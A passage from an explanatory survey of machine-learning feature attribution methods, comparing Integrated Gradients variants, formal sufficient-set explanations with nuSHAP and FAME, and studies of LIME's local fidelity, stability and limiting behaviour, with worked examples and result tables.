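Researchers working on images have studied paths more than baselines. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the straight-line path adds fine texture and noise at the same rate as an object's outline, which causes erratic gradients early in the path. Their path adds broad structure first and detail later. They scored each method by how fast a network's confidence rose as they added pixels in order of attribution, and how fast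 it fell as they removed them. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet18 network, their method scored 0.342, compared with 0.159 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, and took about 16 per cent longer.

The improvement over the straight line is large, but no path scored best in every test. On photographs of pets, with the same type of network, a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image scored 0.546, compared with 0.521 for the new method. In a pilot study on text, the new method approached the performance of ordinary Integrated Gradients only when Kim and colleagues made its path nearly straight. The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, this choice determines which gradient methods score best. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument for the path doesn't guarantee faithful attributions.

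### Noise in deep networks

Averaging along a path removes only some of the noise in the gradients. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, blame training, which rewards correct outputs but doesn't directly limit how sharply the gradients vary. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 photographs and recorded the largest change in the attributions. By this measure, SmoothGrad was 5 to 17 times more stable than Integrated Gradients on six networks. But relative to the size of the attributions, SmoothGrad was clearly more stable on only two networks, about the same on three, and much less stable on one. It also had the lowest score of any method on all six networks in a test that added pixels in order of attribution.

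Myana and colleagues' own method, ERIG, divides each step's change in output among the features using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is feature $i$'s slope and $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. On ResNet101, the largest change in attributions was about 8,000 times smaller than for Integrated Gradients. The relative measure reduces that advantage to a factor of 28, which is still substantial. ERIG also did better at outlining objects, and roughly matched the best earlier method on tests that add or remove pixels.

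Some of this stability comes from spreading credit across features regardless of what the model does. A feature the model ignores has a slope of zero, but its weight is still positive, so ERIG violates sensitivity (b). Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second. At the setting Myana and colleagues recommend for image networks, $\tau = 3$, the ignored input gets 42 per cent of the credit. As $\tau$ grows, the features' shares become equal, which makes the explanation perfectly stable but useless for understanding the model.

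### Models without usable gradients

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, which a rejected applicant or outside auditor rarely has. An auditor could estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly and rerunning the model, but this would take over 150,000 runs for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Supporters can fairly reply that they recommend gradients only for open models. LIME and KernelSHAP remain the practical options for closed ones.

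Trees are a more serious gap, because they are among the best models for tabular data. A tree's slope is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients would assign every feature an attribution of zero, even if the output rose from 0 to 1. The proof of completeness does not apply, since it requires a continuous function. Someone with access to the trees can use TreeSHAP instead.

Words do not vary continuously, so analysts of language models differentiate with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the network. An embedding of all zeros is a common baseline even though it corresponds to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

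People who use language models also tend to ask about large changes, such as deleting a word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution to predict the effects of such changes, and argues that gradients fail because they measure sensitivity to tiny ones. Integrated Gradients covers a larger change, but the example of $x_1 x_2$ shows that it may still not predict the effect of a deletion. It does seem to improve on gradient times input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with public weights, by masking the tokens (words or parts of words) that each method ranked highest. Integrated Gradients did better, but both struggled with film reviews in which many tokens conveyed the sentiment.

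Other researchers adapt the backward pass to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers applied its rules only to the attention blocks, leaving out the other main component. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a later version that computes gradient times input in one backward pass, with altered rules for attention and normalisation. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), combines gradients with attention weights for each token the model generates.

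Altering a model's gradients can greatly improve attributions. *LibraGrad* (2024) rebalanced the gradients of MLP-Mixer-L, an image network, and raised the score of gradient times input from 60.4 to 76.9 on a test where random attributions scored about 50. Integrated Gradients with ordinary gradients scored 63.8. But an altered gradient is no longer the model's exact slope, so its users need evidence that it describes the model, just as users of a surrogate do.

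## The case for explanations with logical guarantees

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang, Alexey Ignatiev and other researchers in automated reasoning want explanations that come with a proof. LIME fits its coefficients to sampled perturbations, so its explanation can fit the sample well and still be wrong for other inputs. SHAP's sum is guaranteed to match the model's output only when all the features are present or none are. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Marques-Silva calls rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth".

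Their own explanations list features that are enough to settle the prediction. If $v$ is the explained input and $f$ the model, a set of features $S$ is sufficient when

$$\text{for every possible input } x:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

In other words, if the features in $S$ keep their values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. An anchor needs this to hold only for most perturbations. The full list of features is always sufficient, so the useful explanations are minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if any one feature is dropped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise.

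For the AND model with both features on, the only minimal set is {A, B}, because switching off either feature changes the output. An OR model, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is on, has two minimal sets for the same input, {A} and {B}. Both features are therefore relevant in both models for this input. Relevance can change with the input. If A is on and B is off, the AND model outputs 0 whether A is on or off, so {B} is the only minimal set and A is irrelevant.

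A related kind of explanation gives a set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed and all other features stayed fixed. For AND with both features on, the smallest such sets are {A} and {B}, and for OR the only one is {A, B}. A rejected loan applicant may find these sets more useful, since they show what would have to change.

A program can find a minimal set by starting with every feature fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step, an automated reasoner searches for an input that agrees with the explained one on the fixed features but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise the program fixes it again. For OR, freeing A first leads to {B} and freeing B first leads to {A}, so two users could get different correct explanations of the same prediction.

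### An irrelevant feature with the higher score

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a decision tree with two on/off features to show how SHAP can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Both features are on in the input being explained.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 1.5 |
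| off | off | −0.5 |

With feature 1 on, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2's value. The only minimal set is therefore feature 1 by itself, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

For SHAP, suppose all four combinations are equally likely. The features are then independent, so marginal and conditional averaging give the same result. The average output is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only feature 1 is known, 1.25 if only feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are. Feature 1 raises the average by 0.25 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

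The cancellation depends on the outputs 1.5 and −0.5, which the tree gives only when feature 1 is off. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of SHAP, which averages over the whole range of inputs. Changing the model's outputs in regions that have no bearing on the prediction can therefore change the scores.

They chose the outputs in such examples to produce the problem, but it also occurs in models that output only 0 or 1. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a model with four on/off features that outputs 1 when feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. If all four are off, the output is 0, and the only minimal set of features that guarantees this output is 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.172, larger in magnitude than the −0.120 for each of the others. *A Refutation of Shapley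 Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features to find out how often an irrelevant feature gets a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. This happened for at least one input in 61.7 per cent of the functions. But each function has 16 inputs, and by their counts the reversal affected about 10 per cent of all inputs. An irrelevant feature had the largest score of all in only 0.16 per cent of inputs. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

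### Sharing out sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues blame the quantity that SHAP shares out, not the Shapley formula. They keep the formula but replace the average output with

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, crediting a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature tree, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the four-feature model, features 2, 3 and 4 get a third each.

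These corrected scores are zero for every irrelevant feature and positive for every relevant one. They also work for categorical predictions, such as "husky" and "wolf", without assigning numbers to the categories. For a numerical prediction, the analyst has to decide how large a change in output counts as a different prediction.

The correction discards information too. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. When A and B are both on, each gets 0.5 whether the function is AND or OR. A user therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether switching off one feature would change the prediction, but could tell immediately from the minimal sets.

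Marques-Silva and colleagues implemented the correction in a tool called nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features and records which feature completes a sufficient set in each. In their experiments, the settings were meant to keep each score within 0.0015 of its exact value with 98.5 per cent probability. Proving sufficiency thousands of times would take too long for a complex model, so nuSHAP checks a sample of inputs instead. It treats a set as sufficient if no input in the sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction.

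They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, explaining 50 inputs from each tabular data set and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both tools used the same samples. The measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of each list. The table shows the average overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by the absolute value of their scores.

| Data set | Model | Features | Average overlap |
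|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 |
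| MNIST | Convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 |

The 2026 paper by Létoffé and colleagues reports the same figures and concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That is fair for MNIST and coil2000 but not for iris or mux6. If the measure is cut off after five features, as the 2025 paper's settings suggest, two identical lists would score 0.97, which is the highest score in the results. That would explain why no comparison scored 1, which the paper treats as surprising.

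Low overlap shows only that the tools rank features differently, and it counts against SHAP only if relevance is the right standard. The corrected scores are also less certain on the larger data sets. For corral and mux6, the samples contained nearly all of the 64 possible inputs, so the test of sufficiency was almost exact. For MNIST, the sample was about 2,930 images out of every possible arrangement of 784 pixels, so a set of features could pass just because no sampled image contradicted it. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be accurate for the model, which removes much of the guarantee that motivated the work.

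nuSHAP is at least practical. It took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, though it was slower on the smallest data sets.

### What SHAP sets out to measure

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to measure relevance. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines SHAP as sharing out the model's average output among the features, and feature 2's score of 0.25 in the tree is correct by that definition. The score also doesn't break the rule that a feature the model ignores must get zero, because the tree uses feature 2 when feature 1 is off.

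*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a score of zero for a feature of "paramount importance" will mislead people, whatever the definition. This is convincing as a warning about how people read SHAP charts. Someone who wants to know which features settled a decision would look at the highest-ranked ones, which would be a mistake in the case of the tree.

But this definition of relevance can also leave out things that people want to know. In the four-feature model with everything off, switching on any one of features 2, 3 and 4 would change the output to 1. If feature 1 were on, none of those changes would affect the output. Feature 1 therefore affects how easily the prediction could change, even though it is irrelevant by definition, and its positive Shapley value reflects that the output can be 1 only while feature 1 is off. Marques-Silva and Huang reject any appeal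 to the sign because, they argue, feature 1 plays no part in producing or changing the prediction. That is true for this input, but a person it describes might well want to know about feature 1.

### Guarantees that cover impossible people

A proof about every possible input has to cover inputs that could never occur. In the earlier loan example, all homeowners had insurance and nobody else did. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who have both a home and insurance. The minimal set for a successful applicant contains both facts, because the model would reject a homeowner without insurance. Among real applicants, either fact alone would guarantee approval, so the proof is correct but makes the explanation longer than necessary.

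An analyst could give the reasoner constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and Gorji and Rubin studied sufficient sets under such constraints in 2022. But the constraints have the same drawback as conditional Shapley values. They make insurance relevant even to a model that uses only home ownership, because insurance is enough to guarantee approval among real applicants. The same would happen if nuSHAP used the lender's past applicants as its sample, giving insurance a corrected score of 0.5.

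### How far the tools scale

The difficulty of finding a minimal set depends on the type of model. Marques-Silva's summary of progress up to 2022 lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among the models for which it can be done in polynomial time. For random forests and boosted trees, the problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice, while for neural networks it is hard in both. The approach is therefore most useful for tabular data, where tree-based models do well.

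A formal guarantee still depends on the software being correct. In 2025, Huang, Ignatiev and colleagues found bugs in PyXAI, a tool that produces formal explanations of tree-based models, including bugs in its explanations of random forests and boosted trees. CRIL, the French laboratory behind PyXAI, hosts files related to these bugs.

A prediction can also have too many minimal sets to list. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least 11 of its 21 features are on. If all 21 are on, any 11 of them form a minimal set, so there are 352,716 minimal sets. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes another way to condense minimal sets into scores, but acknowledges that the number of sets can grow exponentially. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) proves that even a decision tree can have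 exponentially many minimal rules for a class, though many questions about the tree can be answered without listing them.

For neural networks, each check for a counterexample is NP-complete, and the simple procedure needs one check per feature. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work by running the checks on a smaller network, built so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. It then enlarges the smaller network step by step to remove unnecessary features.

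*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs. If the predicted class still scores highest in the worst case the bounds allow, a batch of pixels can vary at once. The bounds have to cover the batch jointly, because two pixels can each be safe to vary alone but not together, like A and B in the OR model. Loose bounds cannot produce a false guarantee, but they can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation.

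Boumazouza and colleagues combined this method with an exact solver to explain small image classifiers. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, the minimal sets contained 224 of the 784 pixels on average and took 14 seconds to find. For a small convolutional network, the figures were 114 pixels and 34 seconds. For two networks that classified traffic signs, the sets had more than 320 pixels. A person can view such a set as a mask over the image but could not use it as a rule.

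These guarantees also cover only tiny changes. In the MNIST tests, each free pixel could vary by at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the proof doesn't apply to greying out a patch, as LIME does. Allowing larger changes would loosen the bounds and make the explanations longer still.

The largest network Boumazouza and colleagues tried was ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional and two linear layers and classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's bounds took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed an average of 241 or 476 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on the configuration. On average, more than half of the pixels stayed fixed, and the fixed set was not guaranteed to be minimal. By comparison, ResNet101, one of the networks that Myana and colleagues explained with gradients, has about a hundred layers.

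## How closely surrogates match the model near the explained input

The easiest objection to test is that LIME's surrogate fits the model poorly near the input it is meant to explain. If a poor fit comes from LIME's random draw of perturbations, drawing more would fix it, but no number of perturbations would help if the method itself is at fault.

### Global features drown out local ones

In an early test, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*) trained a random forest on the half-moons data, a toy problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents. They then used LIME to explain individual predictions.

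With only two features, a plot can show where the forest switches from one class to the other and where LIME's surrogate does. The forest's border winds between the crescents and is steep in places. LIME's straight borders had similar slopes for three points in quite different parts of the plot, and they followed the overall direction of the forest's border instead of its nearest part. For one point, LIME's line sloped up where the nearest part of the forest's border sloped down.

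Laugel and colleagues then scored the surrogates by AUC inside circles of different sizes around each point. AUC here is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random input from one predicted class above a random input from the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. LIME did significantly worse in small circles than in large ones, which is the reverse of what a local explanation should do.

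A surrogate may fit poorly near the explained input because some features have a global influence. In a decision tree, for example, a feature near the root affects almost every prediction, while one near a leaf affects only a few. LIME samples the whole range of the data, so features with a global influence dominate the fit and can hide a local feature, even when the local feature decides the outcome for the explained input.

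A narrower kernel is the obvious remedy. Laugel and colleagues tested this, choosing the best width for each dataset, and also tested their own method. Their method searches in a growing sphere around the explained input until it finds an input with a different label, then samples evenly around that point on the border. The table gives the average AUC within a small radius of each explained input.

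| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower kernel | Sampling at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons data, the default kernel width caused most of the surrogate's poor fit. On the four real datasets, narrowing the kernel changed the score by at most 0.03, and on the tennis data it made the fit slightly worse. LIME's scores on the credit and news data are not far above guessing.

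These results can't fully separate the effect of noise from the effect of the method. A narrower kernel makes the fit more local but also noisier, because few perturbations keep much weight, a problem GLIME and LEMON later addressed. The AUC also favours sampling at the border, since it measures how well a surrogate separates the two labels and not how well it matches the model's probabilities.

### The worst fits were for the most accurate models

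Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a software toolkit that scores linear explanations. They used it on four tabular datasets with six types of classifier, explaining 100 inputs for each and running LIME 50 times on every input.

On one dataset, models predict who often uses caffeine from ten features of people's personalities and backgrounds. LIME's surrogates had high local fidelity for a linear classifier, logistic regression and a random forest, but very low fidelity for a neural network and a support vector classifier, which draws a curved border based on similarity to training examples. Allowing more features in the explanation made little difference, so LIME's cap on the number of features did not cause the low fidelity.

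The neural network and the support vector classifier were also the most accurate models, at 90 and 93 per cent. The forest was right 79 per cent of the time and the two linear models less than 60 per cent. On this dataset, LIME fitted the least accurate models best. This is only one dataset, and the support vector classifier did badly on two of the others, but we would expect this pattern if the accurate models owe their accuracy to curves and interactions that a linear surrogate misses.

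Amparore and colleagues measured fidelity on perturbations generated the same way LIME generates them. They warn that this favours LIME, which fits its coefficients to minimise the error on such perturbations. The low scores are therefore more convincing than the high ones.

They also compared the surrogates with the model at the explained input itself. For one person, the random forest gave a probability of 0.72, and LIME's four-feature surrogates were off by 0.22 on average, even though forests were among the models LIME fitted well.

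### A good average around a bad centre

Burger measured how the error changes with distance from the explained input. The first of three experiments again used half-moons data, but with a neural network as the black box. Burger picked 50 points where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, scattered 3,000 perturbations around each, and fitted a logistic surrogate to them. The test used another 4,500 perturbations from the same distribution.

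| Distance from the explained input | Share of test samples | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The disagreement close to the explained input was about twice the overall figure. A squared disagreement of 0.1094 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.33 between the two probabilities, which is enough to turn a likely outcome into an unlikely one. The overall figure looks much better because so few samples fall near the centre. It is the average of the three regions, weighted by their shares:

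$$0.043 \times 0.1094 \;+\; 0.174 \times 0.0838 \;+\; 0.783 \times 0.0437 \;\approx\; 0.0535$$

(The difference from 0.0536 is due to rounding.) The inner region contributes less than a tenth of this total, so a perfect match between the surrogate and the network there would have improved the overall score only from 0.0536 to about 0.049.

Target-Model Skill compares the surrogate with a constant $r$ that always predicts the network's average output on the fitting perturbations:

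$$\text{TMS} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the constant. The surrogates scored well far from the explained input, but close to it their error was only about a quarter lower than the constant's.

Sampling noise is very unlikely to be the cause, because 3,000 perturbations are plenty to estimate the three parameters of a logistic surrogate with two features. Burger also checked whether the surrogates did worse because they were trained only on the network's yes/no decisions. Training them on its probabilities instead gave practically the same inner error, 0.1093. The surrogates failed because a single smooth slope can't follow a border that curves within the neighbourhood.

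The experiment is a hard test, though, because all 50 points lie on the network's decision border, where its output changes fastest. A surrogate would fit more closely in the flat regions on either side, but borderline applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation. Burger also fitted the surrogates without distance weights, so they were not LIME surrogates. LIME's default weights for tabular data would probably not have helped much, because they fall slowly with distance.

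### Perturbations that resemble no real record

Unrealistic perturbations may also contribute to the poor match. If LIME fits its surrogate to inputs that could never occur, the surrogate may describe how the model behaves on those inputs rather than on realistic ones.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's perturbations come from the same distribution as real data. Their text experiment used newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. For each of 717 posts, they used a two-sample statistical test to compare LIME's perturbed copies with the most similar real posts. The difference was significant for 417 posts with samples of two texts, and for every post with samples of 20 or more. The classifier's outputs also differed for 72 per cent of posts with samples of 20, and for all posts with samples of 200.

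The test's result is unsurprising, because with enough samples it will detect even a trivial difference, and a post with half its words missing obviously differs from a complete one. The image experiment provides even weaker evidence. It compared perturbed copies of one photograph with random photographs that had the same predicted label, and these would differ even if LIME's perturbations looked natural.

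The difference matters only if it harms the explanation. Rahnama and Boström found low fidelity in both experiments, but a larger difference went with lower fidelity only in some cases, so their results at best suggest such harm. They recommend drawing samples from real records near the explained input, an idea Burger later tested.

Burger's second experiment counted how often artificial perturbations are unusual or impossible. Unusual ones arise when the perturbations ignore correlations between features. In breast cancer data, a tumour's mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Adding independent noise to both made 66 per cent of the perturbations look anomalous, compared with 12 per cent when the noise had the same correlation as the data. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both figures were about 7 per cent.

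Preserving correlations did not prevent impossible values. Burger took five numerical columns from a census dataset (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours of work) and added Gaussian noise. The perturbed copies contained an impossible value in 72.9 per cent of cases with independent noise and 73.2 per cent with correlated noise. Nearly all of these cases came from the capital gains and capital losses columns. Both are zero for most people, and noise centred on zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two goes negative in about three quarters of the copies.

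LIME's own sampler broke a constraint in only 0.2 per cent of cases, but that test used a different set of six columns that left out capital gains and losses. The gap between 73 and 0.2 per cent therefore comes mostly from the columns rather than from LIME's sampler. The 73 per cent figure also doesn't apply to LIME's default settings for any columns, because Burger turned off the division into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how, with bins, LIME never draws a value below the lowest one in the training data, so it would not produce a negative capital gain.

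Values that are each possible can still form odd combinations. On the six columns, an anomaly detector flagged 36 per cent of LIME's perturbations, compared with 10 per cent of real records that were not in its training data.

### Different samples, same fit, different explanation

Burger's third experiment, which included the redraw that changed the top feature for 8 per cent of people, also tested how these differences affect an explanation. The random forest used the same six census columns, two numerical and four categorical. For each of 250 people, Burger drew 1,500 samples from the 150 most similar training records, then fitted LIME's weighted linear surrogate. Some other versions shuffled the columns of these samples, which keeps each value realistic but breaks the links between columns. In the last version, LIME generated its own perturbations. Burger tested how closely each surrogate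 matched the forest on the 50 most similar real people outside the training data.

| Samples used to fit the surrogate | Squared error on real neighbours | Gap at the explained input | Top feature changed | Flagged as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbouring records | 0.00642 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% |
| The same, drawn again | 0.00642 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 0.034 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
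| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 0.034 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature in 16 to 20 per cent of cases, about twice as often as drawing again did, but barely changed the fit. If anything, the shuffled versions came slightly closer to the forest at the explained input. An analyst therefore can't use fidelity to choose between the rankings. Burger doesn't call any of them wrong, since different straight lines can capture different aspects of a model with curves and interactions.

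Surrogates fitted to LIME's own samples had 2.7 times as much error on real neighbours as surrogates fitted to real records, and their error was larger in all ten random splits of the data. They also gave probabilities below 0 or above 1 for 18 per cent of the neighbours, compared with 4 per cent for the surrogates fitted to real records.

Burger cautions that this comparison does not isolate a single cause. LIME's perturbations cover a much wider range than the 150 neighbours, come from the whole population and ignore correlations. The shuffled versions also ignored correlations, yet their fit hardly suffered, which suggests that the wide range is the cause. This is only weak evidence, because shuffling the columns of 150 similar people breaks fewer correlations than mixing the whole population.

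The test also favours the surrogates fitted to real neighbours, because it uses the same kind of people they were fitted to. It is the right test for studying the forest's predictions for similar people, but studying its predictions for unusual inputs would require a different one.

### What LIME converges to

Theory separates sampling noise from flaws in the method more cleanly than these experiments can, because a fault that remains when LIME has unlimited perturbations comes from the method.

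*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derived a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of perturbations grows, for a simplified version of tabular LIME and a linear black box. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, also by Garreau and von Luxburg, extended this result to the default software and to any model with bounded outputs.

The good news concerns linear models. If a black box multiplies column $j$ by $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results, LIME's coefficient for that column approaches

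$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \left( m_j^{\text{own}} - m_j^{\text{other}} \right)$$

where $m_j^{\text{own}}$ is the average value of the perturbations in the explained input's bin, and $m_j^{\text{other}}$ is the average over the other bins. LIME therefore recovers the model's coefficient up to a scale factor. The factor makes sense, as it is large and positive for someone whose value is far above everyone else's, and negative for someone whose value is far below.

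The scale factor can also be zero. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the explained input's value is close to 0. With LIME's usual four bins, the value falls in a bin just to one side of the middle, and the factor is about 3.3 in size. With five bins, it falls in the central bin, whose average is 0, and the other four bins together also average 0. The coefficient is then 0 however much the model relies on that column. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a ten-column model and saw all ten coefficients drop to nearly zero when they switched from four bins to five.

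LIME also ignores features that the black box ignores, in that their coefficients approach zero for any bounded model, linear or not. This guarantee depends on drawing each column independently. An analyst who uses real neighbouring records instead, as in Burger's experiment, gets more plausible samples but loses the guarantee.

### Faults that remain in the limit

On tabular data, LIME's explanation depends only on which bins the explained input falls in, because the sampling and the weights both use the bins and ignore the exact values. Two loan applicants whose incomes are at opposite ends of the same bracket get the same coefficients if their other columns also share bins. If the higher earner makes a pound more and crosses into the next bracket, the whole explanation can change. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may be why other researchers found LIME unstable under tiny changes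 to the input.

The bins also guarantee some error at the explained input. The surrogate gives a single prediction for everyone in the same bins, while the black box usually gives them different ones, so the surrogate must be wrong for some of them. In the simplified version, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the error at the explained input converges to a value that is generally not zero, even for a linear black box. Using more bins would shrink this error. Removing the bins would too, but it would rule out explanations such as "income between £20,000 and £30,000".

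**Sign flips** have a different cause. For a model with interactions, changing the kernel width can turn a positive coefficient negative, as happened with the word "came" in text LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same for a column of wine data. The width sets the balance between perturbations near the explained input and those far from it, and a feature can have opposite effects in the two places. Take two on/off features again, both on in the input being explained. Suppose that A raises the output by 0.2 when B is on and lowers it by 0.3 when B is off. If each feature switched off multiplies a perturbation's weight by $r$, A's coefficient is

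$$\beta_A = \frac{0.2 - 0.3\,r}{1 + r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 0.03, so A appears to count in favour of the prediction, but with equal weights ($r = 1$) it is −0.05, so A appears to count against it. The fit uses all four possible inputs, so there are no others to sample.

For a linear model, the kernel width can change the explanation in a simplified version of LIME but not in the default software. In the first analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg used the simplified version to explain the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and got coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished, though both features matter equally. The simplified version weighted perturbations by their actual distance. The default software weights them by the number of changed bins, so the width drops out of the formula for a linear model.

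Trees reveal a flaw in measuring distance by the number of changed bins. A value in the next bin and a value at the far end of the column both count as one changed bin, so LIME can attribute a prediction to a feature because of something the model does far away. In the earlier AND example on a two-column table, each column got a coefficient of about 0.34 for an input in both of the right bins. For an input in the right bin for the first column but at the opposite end of the second, the output is 0, and changing the first column alone would never alter it. The formula still gives the first column a coefficient of 0.22, because LIME counts the distant block where the output is 1 as only one changed bin away.

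A decision tree is a collection of such blocks, and a random forest is an average of trees, so both have the same problem. Garreau and von Luxburg expect it to be less visible in tables with many columns, where an input rarely lines up with a distant block in all columns but one. They suggest basing the weights on the actual values as well as the bins to remedy it.

LIME for text and images doesn't use bins, but it has other limits. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that text LIME gives sensible explanations of simple models. If a model only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and every other word gets 0. Image LIME by default fills a missing patch with the patch's own average colour. *What does LIME really see in images?* implies that a patch of clear sky can therefore get a coefficient near zero even if the classifier relies on it. The sampling scheme also affects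 the coefficients. If a detector recognises a shape only when five patches are all present, each patch gets about 0.06 under a wide kernel, compared with 0.14 for each word when a text model requires five words to be present. This is because image LIME keeps each patch with a probability of one half, so it rarely keeps all five, while text LIME often deletes only a few words.

### What more perturbations would cure

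Using more perturbations would remove most disagreement between reruns. On the drug data, Amparore and colleagues found that LIME picked the same top features from run to run only when the black box was a linear or logistic model. The neural network and the support vector classifier were generally the hardest to explain consistently. Their LEAF framework compares which features are selected in each run, a stricter test than the cosine similarity used to compute the high stability scores in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*.

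The theory guarantees that this variation shrinks toward zero as the number of perturbations grows. The number needed to rank two features depends on how close their limiting coefficients are. If the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.31, the noise has to fall well below 0.01 before the order is stable. If they are equal, as they are for A and B in the AND, no number of perturbations will settle the order, and the features should be reported as tied.

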